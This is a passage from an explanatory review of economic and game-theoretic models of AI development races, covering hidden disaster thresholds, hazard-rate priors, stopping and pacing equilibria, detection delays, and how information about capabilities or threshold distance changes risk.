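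Testing can prove the step sound or flawed, and Bai assumes that proof of a flaw would arrive faster. Finding neither proof is therefore evidence that the step is sound. Suppose testing proves a flaw, if there is one, at a rate of 1 a year, and proves soundness, if the step is sound, at a rate of 0.5 a year. A player that starts out 50 percent confident the step is sound and finds neither proof is 62 percent confident after a year and 73 percent after two. The longer it tests without a result, the more it wants to act, and the more it worries that its rival has reached the same point.

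A lone decision-maker would test until its confidence passed a fixed level. With a competitor, no fixed level works, because a rival that could predict it would move just before the player reached it. Fairly pessimistic players test for a while and then stop at a random time. More optimistic ones may skip testing and choose at random between the risky and the safe action. This can happen even if testing is free, because the time it takes still gives the rival a chance to move first. Making safety tests cheaper might therefore not lead racers to test more.

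Bai contrasts this with a race in which players can see each other launch but cannot always see each other quit. In that race, a rival that hasn't launched may have found a flaw and quit, so each player tests for longer before launching. Players have less reason to wait when they cannot see launches.

Firms in Moscarini and Squintani's *Competitive Experimentation with Private Information* (2007) begin the race with private estimates of its difficulty, and each watches whether its competitor is still in the race. A competitor that stays is presumably optimistic, which reassures the firm, and one that leaves gives the firm a reason to leave too. This herding can leave society with too little research because pessimistic firms quit too soon. AI companies could herd in the same way, either by taking each other's spending as a sign that the threshold is within reach or by becoming discouraged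 together.

### How racers can become more sceptical and be in more danger

This example replaces the project with a threshold at an unknown distance. The threshold exists with probability 50 percent and, if it exists, is equally likely to lie at any point between 0 and 10 units of progress from the start. If a racer advances 6 units without crossing it, the racer's belief that the threshold exists should fall from 50 to 29 percent, but the chance that the next unit crosses it rises from 5 to 7.1 percent.

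Counting cases makes this less strange. Suppose there are twenty equally likely places for the threshold, ten on the racer's path and ten standing for the possibility that it does not exist. At the start, the chance that the threshold is on the path is ten in twenty, or 50 percent, and the chance that it is in the next unit is one in twenty, or 5 percent. After six uneventful units, fourteen places remain, four of them on the path. The chance that the threshold is on the path is now four in fourteen, or 29 percent, and the chance that it is in the next unit is one in fourteen, or 7.1 percent. Each safe step removes a place from the path, which lowers the path's total share but makes each remaining place likelier, including the next one.

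*The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) derives the general formulas. If the threshold exists with prior probability L and is equally likely to be at any of n steps, then after i steps without reaching it, the probability that it exists is L(n − i)/(n − iL), and the probability of reaching it at the next step is L/(n − iL). The paper also describes a geneticist whose dean had said he might telephone between ten and eleven. The geneticist was putting bottles of flies to sleep for a few minutes at a time to inspect them, and an interruption would let the flies wake and escape. By half past ten, he thought the dean was less likely to call at all, but he was more nervous about starting the next bottle. Both reactions were right, because the chance of a call in the next few minutes had risen while the chance of any call had fallen.

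The probability that the threshold exists helps a racer decide whether to prepare for a world beyond it, while the probability of crossing it in the next unit of progress helps the racer decide whether to take precautions before that unit. Suppose a safety measure removes the danger from one unit but causes 6 percent as much loss as a disaster would. The measure isn't worth taking at the start, when the danger is 5 percent. After four uneventful units, the danger is 6.25 percent and the measure is worth taking, even though the racer now thinks the threshold probably doesn't exist.

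People find this hard. Falk and colleagues gave 61 American students versions of the problem about a letter missing from a desk or a late-night bus. Only 12 saw that the overall chance should fall while the chance at the next step should rise, and none produced the right numbers. Many held one of the two probabilities constant. The students had no stake in the outcome, and a company's analysts would presumably do the arithmetic. But a developer that reused last year's estimate of the risk per step would make one of the same mistakes and fail to notice when caution became urgent.

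### The shape of the prior

In the two-firm project, a year without success made success less likely the next year, whereas with the hidden threshold, a step without crossing made crossing more likely at the next step. The difference comes from the racer's prior, its belief before seeing any evidence, which can imply a constant, falling or rising hazard rate. The table compares three priors that are the same for the first unit of progress.

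| Belief about the threshold | Chance of crossing, first unit | After 3 quiet units | After 6 | After 9 | Chance of 6 quiet units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard: it exists, and each unit has the same 5% chance of crossing it | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 74% |
| Falling hazard: it exists with probability 50%, and each unit then has a 10% chance of crossing it | 5% | 4.2% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 77% |
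| Rising hazard: it exists with probability 50%, and then lies in one of the first ten units, each equally likely | 5% | 5.9% | 7.1% | 9.1% | 70% |

If the hazard is constant, as in the memoryless race, a racer has no reason to change its behavior just because the threshold hasn't been reached yet. If the hazard is falling, the lack of a crossing so far is a reason to put less effort into pursuing a prize and to worry less about a disaster. If the hazard is rising, it is a reason to keep pursuing a prize and to take more care to avoid a disaster. When the threshold could bring both, a rising hazard makes racing more attractive and caution more urgent.

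The effect on effort can be large. Suppose crossing is worth 100 and each unit of progress costs 6. In the bottom row, the first unit costs more than its expected return of 5, but the search is still barely worth starting because the odds improve along the way. Once it starts, the racer should not give up before the tenth unit. A racer with a falling hazard would not start at this cost. At a lower cost per unit, it would start but quit later, like the firms in Malueg and Tsutsui's model.

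Few people in the AI debate state a hazard rate, but their arguments often imply one. Sceptics who point to decades of failed predictions assume a falling hazard, because they treat each year without self-improving AI as further evidence that the idea is wrong or the goal very remote. People who expect self-improvement soon tend to assume a rising hazard. They see AI taking over a finite list of research tasks one by one, so they think the threshold must lie among the shrinking number that people still do. That argument is weaker if full automation might not be enough, as Cunningham and his colleagues warn. People who say they have no idea how far away the threshold is come closest to assuming a constant hazard.

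The post *hope function*, on the forum LessWrong, uses the work of Falk and colleagues against the sceptics' argument. It compares searching the desk with checking every year whether anyone has created AI, and concludes that this answers a common way of scoffing at past forecasts. A forecaster can lose some confidence that AI will ever arrive and still think its arrival next year more likely than before. This defence works only for a forecaster whose prior had a rising hazard, and not for one who keeps moving the last possible date.

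*Never-ending Search for Innovation* (2024) describes another way that failure can raise hope. A researcher has a large and varied set of projects, all of which may fail. Each failure can make the researcher more optimistic about the remaining projects, and the best plan may be to keep searching for ever. If AI research offers that much variety, even a long stall might not end the race.

The shape of the hazard also depends on how one measures progress. Suppose the threshold exists with probability 50 percent and, if so, is equally likely to lie within each of the next three tenfold increases in computing power. If it has not already been crossed, the chance of crossing it is 17 percent during the first increase, 20 percent during the second and 25 percent during the third. The hazard per tenfold increase therefore rises, but the hazard per unit of added computing power falls to about an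 eighth of its previous value each time, because each increase adds ten times as many units as the one before. If developers kept multiplying their computing power by ten at regular intervals, the yearly hazard would rise. It also depends on speed, since a racer that covers two units a year instead of one takes on two units' worth of risk.

Waiting will not settle which prior is right. All three priors in the table gave six quiet units a probability between 70 and 77 percent, so observing them barely favours one over another. Yet someone who holds the rising prior now thinks the next unit is twice as dangerous as someone who holds the falling prior does. To agree more closely, they would need evidence about the self-improvement loop itself, such as whether each gain in research ability is producing a larger or smaller gain than the one before.

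## Models of firms approaching a disaster threshold they cannot see

A firm's caution does little good if its rival keeps advancing towards the same danger. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms facing a hidden disaster threshold. Each firm advances its technology at the same fixed speed until it chooses to stop, after which it cannot restart. A firm's profit rises with its own technology level and falls with its rival's. While either firm is advancing, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits.

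Neither firm knows where the threshold lies, but both know the hazard rate at every level of technology, and it never falls as technology advances. The hazard rate depends only on the leader's level, because a follower is only reaching levels that the leader has already passed safely. Once both firms stop advancing, the danger ends and they keep earning from the technology they have.

### The rule for stopping

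Each further step raises a firm's future profits by some percentage but risks losing all of them. The firm should therefore continue as long as the percentage gain exceeds the chance of disaster. A step that would raise profits by 8 percent is worth a 5 percent risk but not a 10 percent risk.

The gain depends on where the rival stands, and Fudenberg and Koh use this to derive two bounds on how far the leader goes. The upper bound is the level at which two neck-and-neck firms would each stop if each expected the other to stay where it is. In a race that expectation is wrong, because the rival advances too and cancels the gain in market share. Firms can therefore go much further than is good for them. They don't go beyond the upper bound, because a firm left racing alone there would stop at once. A firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and stop too, so neither has a reason to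 continue.

The lower bound is the level at which a firm would stop if its rival had stayed at the starting point. The last firm to stop always faces a rival at or beyond that point. In this model a more advanced rival makes further progress more valuable, so the last firm goes at least as far as the lower bound.

### An example with a fixed prize

Suppose the firms split an income of 1 a year. A firm at level x whose rival is at level y receives the share e^(0.2x) / (e^(0.2x) + e^(0.2y)). Economists call this a logit rule. A lead of one unit brings 55 percent of the income, and a lead of five units brings 73 percent. The hazard rate at level t is 0.02t.

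Under this rule, one more unit of progress raises a firm's income by about 0.2 times the rival's share. When the firms are tied, that gain is 10 percent, which equals the hazard at level 5. If the rival is still at the start, the gain falls as the firm pulls ahead, and it equals the hazard at about level 3.4. The frontier therefore stops somewhere between levels 3.4 and 5. The cumulative hazard by level t is 0.01t², so the chance of a disaster on the way is between 11 and 22 percent. Two cooperating firms would not advance at all, because progress only moves a fixed income from one to the other.

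In the table, a firm's expected income is its final share multiplied by the chance that no disaster happens. In the middle rows, the rival makes its best response.

| | Frontier stops at | Chance of disaster | First stopper's share | First stopper's expected income | Rival's expected income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both stop at the start | 0 | 0% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One stops at the start | 3.4 | 11% | 34% | 0.30 | 0.59 |
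| One stops at level 3 | 4.3 | 17% | 43% | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| Both stop at level 5 | 5 | 22% | 50% | 0.39 | 0.39 |

The firms cannot both stay at the start, because either could raise its expected income from 0.50 to 0.59 by advancing alone. A firm gets less by stopping before level 5 than by continuing to it, so with these numbers both firms advance to level 5, the upper bound.

Stronger competition makes the outcome worse. If the slope of the sharing rule is 0.4 instead of 0.2, the upper bound moves to level 10, where the chance of disaster would be 63 percent. Firms may not go that far, because a firm may now prefer to accept second place. If the firms care almost equally about present and future income, there is an equilibrium in which one stops at level 5.6 and the other at 7.1, with a 39 percent chance of disaster.

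More danger has the opposite effect. If the slope is 0.2 but the hazard is twice as high at every level, the firms stop at level 2.5 and the chance of disaster falls from 22 to 12 percent. This result holds only if the firms know how dangerous the technology is. If they assumed the original hazard when the true one was twice as high, they would still go to level 5, and the chance of disaster would be 39 percent.

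It also requires the danger to end when development does. Fudenberg and Koh consider what happens if a powerful technology remains dangerous after development stops. Firms then compare the gain from each further step with the permanent risk it adds, and they care less about the added risk when the existing risk is already high. Suppose the discount rate is 10 percent, and a step raises profits by 10 percent but adds 2 percentage points to the yearly risk of disaster. Firms would refuse the step if the yearly risk were already 5 percent but take it if the risk were 20 percent.

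### Late news of a stop

The firms stop at the upper bound only because each sees at once when the other stops, which section one calls perfect conduct information. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that each firm learns of the other's stop after a random delay. Until the rival notices, the firm that stopped first loses ground and the danger continues.

If firms take longer than a critical length of time, on average, to notice that a rival has stopped, there is an equilibrium in which both race until disaster strikes, though there may also be equilibria in which they stop. In the paper's numerical example, disaster strikes after an average of one year while either firm is advancing. Advancing raises a firm's own profit at a rate of 50 percent a year and lowers its rival's at a rate of 25 percent, and the discount rate is 10 percent. Stopping together is worth 10 times a year's current profit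 to each firm, while racing on is worth 1.2 times. The critical delay is 15 years, so stopping first is worthwhile even if the rival has only a 6 percent chance of noticing before disaster strikes.

The critical delay is shorter when firms are less patient and the danger is closer to the gain from progress. With a discount rate of 30 percent and a hazard of 0.6 a year, the critical delay is 2.3 years.

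When each firm can detect faster than this that the other has stopped, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium in the numerical example. Each firm would still rather stop second, because it keeps the small lead it gains before it detects the other's stop. The firms may therefore overshoot the upper bound while each waits for the other to stop. The overshoot is short if detection is fast, because a firm gains little by racing on while both still risk disaster. Fudenberg and Koh's limit on the average overshoot shrinks roughly in proportion to the detection delay.

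### Doubts about whether the rival will ever stop

In the model so far, each firm knows that the other is rational. Fudenberg and Koh then allow each firm to be, with some probability, a type that never stops racing. A rational firm that hears nothing from its rival cannot tell whether the news is late or the rival will never stop. "Trust" in this model is a firm's belief that its rival is rational.

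The results depend on which of three zones the level of trust falls into:

- With low trust, no rational firm ever stops, and disaster is certain.
- With medium trust, there is an equilibrium in which rational firms stop together at once and another in which they never stop.
- With high trust, a rational firm is willing to stop first, so two rational firms are unlikely to race for ever.

When firms can detect sooner that a rival has stopped, stopping together on an agreed date requires more trust and stopping first requires less, so the boundaries between the zones move in opposite directions. Under an agreement, each firm is tempted to keep going until it has confirmed that the other has stopped, and faster detection makes this more tempting by shortening the wait. A firm will stop first only if it expects a rational rival to follow soon, and faster detection makes the rival follow sooner.

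The table shows the effect for the less patient firms above, when each is 60 percent confident that the other is rational.

| Average delay before a stop becomes known | Trust zone | What two rational firms do |
|---|---|---|
| More than 2.9 years | Medium | Stop together at once, or race until disaster |
| 1.1 to 2.9 years | Low | Race until disaster |
| Less than 1.1 years | High | Usually one stops and the other follows, if the delay is well below 1.1 years |

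Cutting the delay from four years to two would therefore eliminate the equilibrium in which both firms stop early. Cutting it further would make early stopping possible again, but in a different form. In the model, the chance that two rational firms race forever is at most 13 percent with a delay of three months, and at most 6 percent as the delay approaches zero.

In Fudenberg and Koh's own example, the same reversal happens when trust is only about 8 percent, with the cut-offs at 2.3 years and 7 months. At that level of trust, two rational firms would meet in fewer than one in a hundred races. Even at 60 percent, at least one firm never stops in 64 percent of races, and then the other cannot prevent disaster. Better detection helps rational rivals coordinate, but it can't stop a firm that would continue anyway.

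### Slowing down instead of stopping

A firm in *Racing to Ruin* can only race or stop for good. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let two firms change speed whenever they like, while a safety level rises steadily but more slowly than the firms can move at full speed. The safety level represents the state of safety research and of the institutions that deal with AI. There is no risk while both firms are at or below it. Once the leader is above it, a disaster can happen, and the risk may grow as the leader gets further above it. A pause does not end the danger until the safety level has caught up.

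Two firms at the safety level can pace by advancing exactly as fast as safety does. If one firm is ahead, it may slow down until the other catches up, and then they pace together. Whether this is an equilibrium depends on the hazard. Suppose that going at full speed raises a firm's own profit at a rate of 20 percent a year and lowers its rival's at a rate of 10 percent a year, and that the hazard is the same at any distance above the safety level.

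| Speed of safety progress, as a share of full speed | Only racing is an equilibrium | Racing and pacing are both equilibria | Pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Hazard below 8% a year | 8% to 16% | Above 16% |
| 50% | Below 5% | 5% to 10% | Above 10% |
| 90% | Below 1% | 1% to 2% | Above 2% |

In the middle row, both firms' profits grow by 10 percent a year if they race and by 5 percent if they pace. When the hazard is below 5 percent, both firms would rather race because the extra growth is worth the risk. An agreement between them would then not slow them down, even if the disaster would harm everyone else far more than them, because the model counts only the firms' lost profits.

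When the hazard is between 5 and 10 percent, both firms would prefer that both pace, but neither can achieve this alone. If the rival is going to race anyway, a firm does better by racing too, because racing adds 10 percentage points a year to its own profit growth compared with pacing, which is more than the hazard. The firms are in a coordination game, like Conitzer's neighbours with their candles. In an example from Fudenberg and Koh, a leader facing a rival that always races would earn 0.340 by slowing down until the rival caught up and 0.345 by continuing to race. Above 10 percent, the leader would gain by pacing for a while even against such a rival, so permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium.

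Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain because the firms give up less growth. Patience can also help. But if the hazard grows in proportion to the distance above the safety level, racing is still an equilibrium for some hazards, even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

Firms can also race for so long that slowing down is no longer in their interest. In the middle row, the hazard is 8 percent and the discount rate is 15 percent. If two firms have raced for more than about 2.3 years since passing the safety level, each does better by racing forever than by pausing until safety catches up. The pause would expose them to the same yearly hazard for more than 2.3 years, and their profits would not grow during it. Caution is therefore most attractive to these firms early on, when they have taken the least risk and seen the least evidence of danger.

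### Hidden progress

Fudenberg and Koh represent the gap between a firm's internal and public models as a fixed delay between developing a capability and deploying it. The rival cannot see the capability during this delay, so a firm that secretly speeds up can build a lead before its rival responds. When the hazard is low, pacing is impossible whatever the delay. When the hazard is high enough, pacing survives any delay. In between, pacing survives only if the delay is short.

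For the firms in the middle row of the table, with a discount rate of 15 percent, the longest delay that still allows pacing is:

| Hazard above the safety level | Longest delay |
|---|---|
| 5.2% a year | 5 months |
| 5.5% | 1 year |
| 6% | 2.1 years |
| 8% | 8.2 years |

With these numbers, a few months of secrecy would matter only if the hazard were barely high enough to make pacing worthwhile. But the model assumes that a capability produces neither profit nor danger until the firm deploys it, which fits a chatbot better than a system that does AI research. A laboratory using such a research system internally might cross the self-improvement threshold before releasing anything. Secrecy would then be more dangerous than the table indicates, because both the advantage and the disaster could come before the rival knew the system existed.

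Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could gain by committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance to an outside evaluator such as METR. Their warning that faster news can destroy an agreed stop is about news that a rival has stopped, which firms receive after a delay in *Racing to Ruin*. It does not apply to news of how far a rival has come.

### A decisive prize for the leader

In both models, a firm that falls behind keeps earning and loses market share gradually. It could lose far more if crossing the self-improvement threshold also brought a prize. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) studies the extreme case, a winner-takes-all race to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do everything the human mind can.

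Suppose success is worth 100 to the winner and nothing to the loser, deployment costs 5, and there is a 50 percent chance of a catastrophe in which each player loses 200. A player that deploys expects 50 − 100 − 5 = −55, while a player whose rival deploys first expects −100. Deploying is better by 45, and would still be if each player lost 2,000 in a catastrophe, because both suffer that loss whoever deploys. Tan calls the conditions under which players deploy despite expecting a loss the "suicide region". This region grows as the loss from a catastrophe increases, because a larger loss lowers the expected payoff from deploying without making either player less willing to deploy.

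The cost cancels only because Tan compares deploying first with letting the rival deploy. If neither deployed, each would get 0, and a player that expected its rival to hold back would also hold back. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can both end up holding back, because one firm's stop can lead the other to stop. Tan's result describes racers who already expect their rival to deploy if they don't. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that firms may race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off, but only above a critical market size.

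A less extreme prize can still dominate a laboratory's decision. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models laboratories that share the risk of catastrophe and compete for commercial leadership. Arriving a year earlier multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by 2.5. The model covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three racing laboratories complete this period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If they followed a common rule that maximised their joint value, they would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 6 percent.

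Gan measures each laboratory's reluctance to wait by the smallest reduction in total hazard for which it would accept a month's delay. Under the common rule, that reduction is 0.25 percentage points. For a racing laboratory it is 8.3 points, of which 0.25 come from impatience, 0.5 from ignoring the danger to the other two laboratories, and 7.5 from competing for the prize. If the prize did not depend on speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 percent to 12 percent.

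These figures follow from a scenario and do not estimate the real risk. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan chose the strength of the contest so that racing laboratories would devote half their computing power to research, and that choice largely determines the 7.5 points. The calculation does show that impatience and shared danger alone could not make laboratories race that fast in this scenario.

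### More firms, and unequal ones

Fudenberg and Koh note that their upper bound in *Racing to Ruin* still holds with more than two firms, provided every firm sees when any other stops. But in a race for a prize, more firms can mean more danger. In Gan's scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 53 percent with two laboratories, 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four. These figures assume that if all laboratories move at the same speed, the total hazard at that speed doesn't depend on how many there are. If each new laboratory adds its own danger instead, each may slow down as more join, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

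In both of Fudenberg and Koh's models, the firms have the same abilities, and a stop becomes known equally fast whichever firm stops. *Agreements Have a Clock*, also by Gan (2026), considers two countries that agree to pause when one is six months ahead. The follower gets about four fifths of its initial progress by absorbing the leader's advances. It has less to absorb as the gap narrows, so it would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped.

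That margin shrinks during the pause because both countries keep adding computing power. After two years, a follower that secretly resumed development could catch up in under six months. In Gan's example, the time to catch up falls below 6.9 months about 19 months into the pause, and from then on the burden of preventing cheating outweighs the benefit of the pause. A detection delay that is short enough when a pause begins may therefore be too long later. *Racing to Ruin* uses fixed delays, so it leaves out this change.

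### What happens if the firms disagree about the danger

The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model agree on the hazard at every level of technology. The model's stopping rule also depends on the hazard never falling. If the hazard fell, as it does for someone who increasingly doubts that the threshold exists, firms that survived the early stages might have no reason to stop later.

AI experts disagree about the size of the hazard. In a survey in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), 43 percent agreed that people generally overstate the catastrophic risks of advanced AI, although 77 percent thought technical researchers should be concerned about them. *Why They Disagree* (2025) examined debates between prominent figures and found that disputes about existential risk are about how AI will develop and what it will cause, rather than which outcomes are desirable.

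To see the effect of disagreement, return to the fixed prize with a slope of 0.2. One firm still believes that the hazard is 0.02t, and the other believes that it is half as high. Each knows what the other thinks, neither changes its mind, and both care almost equally about present and future income. Two worried firms would stop at level 5, and two optimistic ones at level 10. With one of each, there is more than one equilibrium:

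| | Worried firm stops at | Optimistic firm stops at | Chance of disaster if the worried firm is right | If the optimist is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both expect the optimist to give way first | 5 | 5 | 22% | 12% |
| Both expect the worried firm to give way first | 4.1 | 7.1 | 39% | 22% |

In the second row, the worried firm stops earlier than it would against a rival that shared its view. It knows that the optimist will continue for longer, and it considers every further step that draws the optimist on too dangerous. Its caution reduces the risk somewhat, but the optimist decides how far the technology goes. When the worried firm stops at the upper bound, that no longer guarantees that its rival will stop too, even with instant detection and complete trust in the rival's rationality.

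Adding more firms makes it more likely that one of them is badly mistaken. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, model people who all want what is best for everyone but estimate the value of an action with random errors. If any of them can act alone, the most optimistic person decides whether it happens. When the action does harm equal to one standard deviation of the errors, a single person wrongly goes ahead 16 percent of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one does so is about 50 percent. AI firms probably make less independent errors because they read the same research, so adding firms would raise the chance by less.

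Firms may also disagree about whose technology is safer. *Racing to Ruin* rules this out by making the hazard the same whichever firm leads, but in Tan's model such disagreement gives a player a further reason to race. Suppose the player above still gives itself a 50 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe but gives its rival only 30 percent. The player's estimate of the advantage of deploying first rises from 45 to 85, because it thinks it is also sparing everyone a more dangerous system. The extra 40 grows in proportion to the harm a catastrophe would do, so a player that fears catastrophe more is keener to deploy first. If each player thinks its own technology is safer, at least one is wrong, but both hurry.

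What rivals can learn from a firm's decision to stop depends on why the firms disagree. If a worried firm has seen test results that a more optimistic firm has not, its decision to stop is evidence of danger, and the optimist may revise its estimate and stop as well. Bostrom and colleagues recommend that a person about to act make a similar correction by considering why everyone else with the same opportunity has held back. If the firms have seen the same results and interpret them differently, the optimist learns nothing new about the danger and may simply conclude that a timid rival has left it the market.

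## Models of what better information does to a race

Firms approaching a disaster threshold go too far if they underestimate the hazard. This suggests that racers should measure the threshold as accurately as they can, though whether measuring it accurately would make them safer depends on what lies beyond it.

### One measurement, two results

In this example, two players each choose once between racing and pausing. The self-improvement threshold is equally likely to be near or far. In the disaster case, racing towards a near threshold hurts both players. In the prize case, a player that races alone towards a near threshold gains a decisive advantage, but racing towards a far one wastes money. If both players pause, both get 0. For the other outcomes, the table shows one player's payoffs, and the rival's mirror them. The rows for an unknown threshold are averages of the near and far rows.

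| Case | Threshold | Both race | Player races alone | Rival races alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster | Far | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Disaster | Near | −6 | −4 | −5 |
| Disaster | Unknown | −2.5 | −1 | −3 |
| Prize | Far | −8 | −8 | 0 |
| Prize | Near | −4 | 6 | −6 |
| Prize | Unknown | −6 | −1 | −3 |

In the disaster case, players who don't know where the threshold is face a coordination game. A player does best to pause if the rival pauses (0 instead of −1) and to race if the rival races (−2.5 instead of −3), so mutual pausing and mutual racing are both equilibria. A public measurement removes the need for trust. If the threshold is far, racing is dominant and both players gain 1. If it is near, pausing is dominant and both get 0. The average payoff of 0.5 is better than either equilibrium without the measurement.

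In the prize case, pausing is the dominant strategy for players who don't know where the threshold is, so both pause and get 0. If a public measurement shows that the threshold is far, they still pause. If it shows that the threshold is near, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, so both race and each loses 4. The measurement lowers the average payoff from 0 to −2.

The measurement is perfectly accurate in both cases. In the disaster case, learning that the threshold is near gives each player a self-interested reason to do what is best for both. In the prize case, players who don't know the distance hold back for fear of wasting 8 on a distant threshold. Once they know the threshold is near, that fear no longer restrains them. *Relational Communication* (2019) describes a similar effect in long-term relationships, where public information can make cooperation harder to sustain because the parties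 can no longer balance temptation in one situation against restraint in another. Two farmers who don't know whose field will flood can agree to share the loss, but if they know in advance, the one whose field will stay dry has no reason to agree.

Players may want to measure the threshold even when measuring leaves them both worse off. In the prize case, if only one player secretly measures it, that player races alone when the threshold is near and averages 3, while its rival averages −3. If both measure, each averages −2. Each player therefore does better by measuring, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither measured. In the disaster case, each player also wants to measure, but both gain from it. So a company's willingness to pay for better forecasts of the threshold is not evidence that the forecasts make the race safer.

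An unreliable measurement can do harm in the disaster case too. Suppose a test that is right 80 percent of the time indicates that the threshold is far, leaving a 20 percent chance that it is near. Racing is the dominant strategy at those odds, but when both race, each expects to lose 0.4. The average across both possible test results is −0.2, which is worse than if both had paused without a test. The test must be right more than six times in seven for the average to be better than mutual pausing.

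For someone deciding alone, more information is never a disadvantage, because it can always be ignored. *On the Hardness of Signaling* (2014) traces that result to the statistician David Blackwell, and credits the economist Jack Hirshleifer with first observing that more information can make market outcomes worse. More information does help when all players have identical payoffs, but there is no general guarantee outside such special cases. Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues proved in *Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014) that almost any game allows some small change that gives players more information and leaves a player worse off. The effect of better information on an AI race therefore depends on the payoffs, particularly on whether the racers mainly expect a prize or a disaster.

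### Knowing how capable the rivals are

Fudenberg and Koh studied races in which firms learn late that a rival has sped up or stopped. Most other published models of information in AI races also deal with uncertainty about who is ahead, rather than about how far away the threshold is. The racers in these models may not know their relative positions, but they know what kind of contest they are in.

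*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that started this line of work. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. Otherwise, the AI causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 in a disaster and 1 − e if a rival succeeds. The value e, called enmity, ranges from 0, for a team that doesn't mind who wins, to 1, for a team that considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

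When two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level depends on the gap Δ between them. If the leader chooses a safety level s, the other team can overtake it by choosing a level just below s − Δ, and winning this way is worth about s − Δ to that team. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s to it, where e is the enmity between the teams. The leader can therefore keep its lead only if s is at most Δ/e. With an enmity of 1 and a gap of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and has a 70 percent chance of causing a disaster.

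This table gives the chance of disaster with two teams, from the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice*.

| Enmity | Maximum capability | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 5% | 12% |

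A race is always safest when teams don't know their own capabilities. A team without this information has an even chance of winning, and if capabilities vary widely, cutting corners on safety is unlikely to change the result. If a team knows it is weak, it has more reason to cut corners, because otherwise it will win only if its rival is even weaker.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, telling teams their rivals' capabilities usually raises the risk further. When each team knows only its own capability, the winner takes risks only if it is weak, which requires both teams to be weak. When capabilities are public, the winner takes risks whenever the race is close, however strong the teams are. As the range of capabilities grows, the chance that both teams are weak falls much faster than the chance that they are close. The exception in the fourth row occurs when capability matters little and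 enmity is moderate. In that case, weak teams cut corners more when they can't see their rivals' capabilities than when they can.

Ignorance protects less when there are more competitors. With five teams, an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 2, the chance of disaster is 60 percent even if no team knows anything, and about 67 percent in the other two scenarios.

Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI researchers in 2013 were close to the safest scenario. Research groups knew what staff and money they had, but not how hard AI was or which approach would work, so they couldn't judge their own chances. In the model, not knowing the distance to the threshold therefore means not knowing one's own position. On this reading, measuring that distance could make the race more dangerous, because each team could better judge its chances from its resources.

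### When a small lead is decisive

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins, so the smallest advantage decides the race. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. In its model, two states compete for a powerful military technology, and their scores determine their chances of winning through the same logit rule that divided the firms' income in the fixed-prize example. The slope of the rule is called the race's decisiveness. When decisiveness is 0, each state wins half the time whatever it does. As decisiveness grows, the state with the higher score becomes more likely to win.

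Publishing states' capabilities can calm the race if they turn out to be far apart, or intensify it if they turn out to be close. The table applies the model to two states that know the gap between them and have an enmity of 0.9.

| Decisiveness | Chance that a score 0.1 higher wins | Disaster risk, no gap | Disaster risk, gap of 0.5 | Disaster risk, gap of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 0% | 5% | 5% |
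| 6 | 65% | 63% | 46% | 10% |
| 20 | 88% | 89% | 54% | 4% |

When decisiveness is 2, equally capable states take no risks, because giving up safety improves their chances of winning too little. When it is 20, the same two states almost abandon safety. A capability gap of 1 puts the leader so far ahead that it can be completely safe, and most of the remaining danger comes from the small chance that a reckless laggard wins.

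Whether states should know each other's capabilities depends on the average danger across all the capability gaps that might exist between them. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that, with an enmity of 0.9 and a maximum capability of 1.44, public capabilities are safer than private ones when decisiveness is below about 6 and more dangerous when it is higher. It is never safer for states to know only their own capabilities than to know none.

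In that example, a state's knowledge of its own capability raises the risk of disaster more than its knowledge of its rival's. If decisiveness grows without limit, the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* apply again. They give a disaster risk of about 49 percent whether each state knows only its own capability or also its rival's, compared with 20 percent if neither state knows either capability. AI developers can hardly avoid learning what their own systems can do, so the safest scenario may not be available to them.

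In a plain-language summary of their model, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager conclude that publishing capabilities is hazardous only in highly decisive races. They also note that leading AI laboratories regularly published their results while still investing in safety, which Armstrong and colleagues' model would not predict. If research is even moderately unpredictable, laboratories that know they are close may still decide that cutting corners is not worth the danger. But Emery-Xu and colleagues warn against relying heavily on any single model, including their own.

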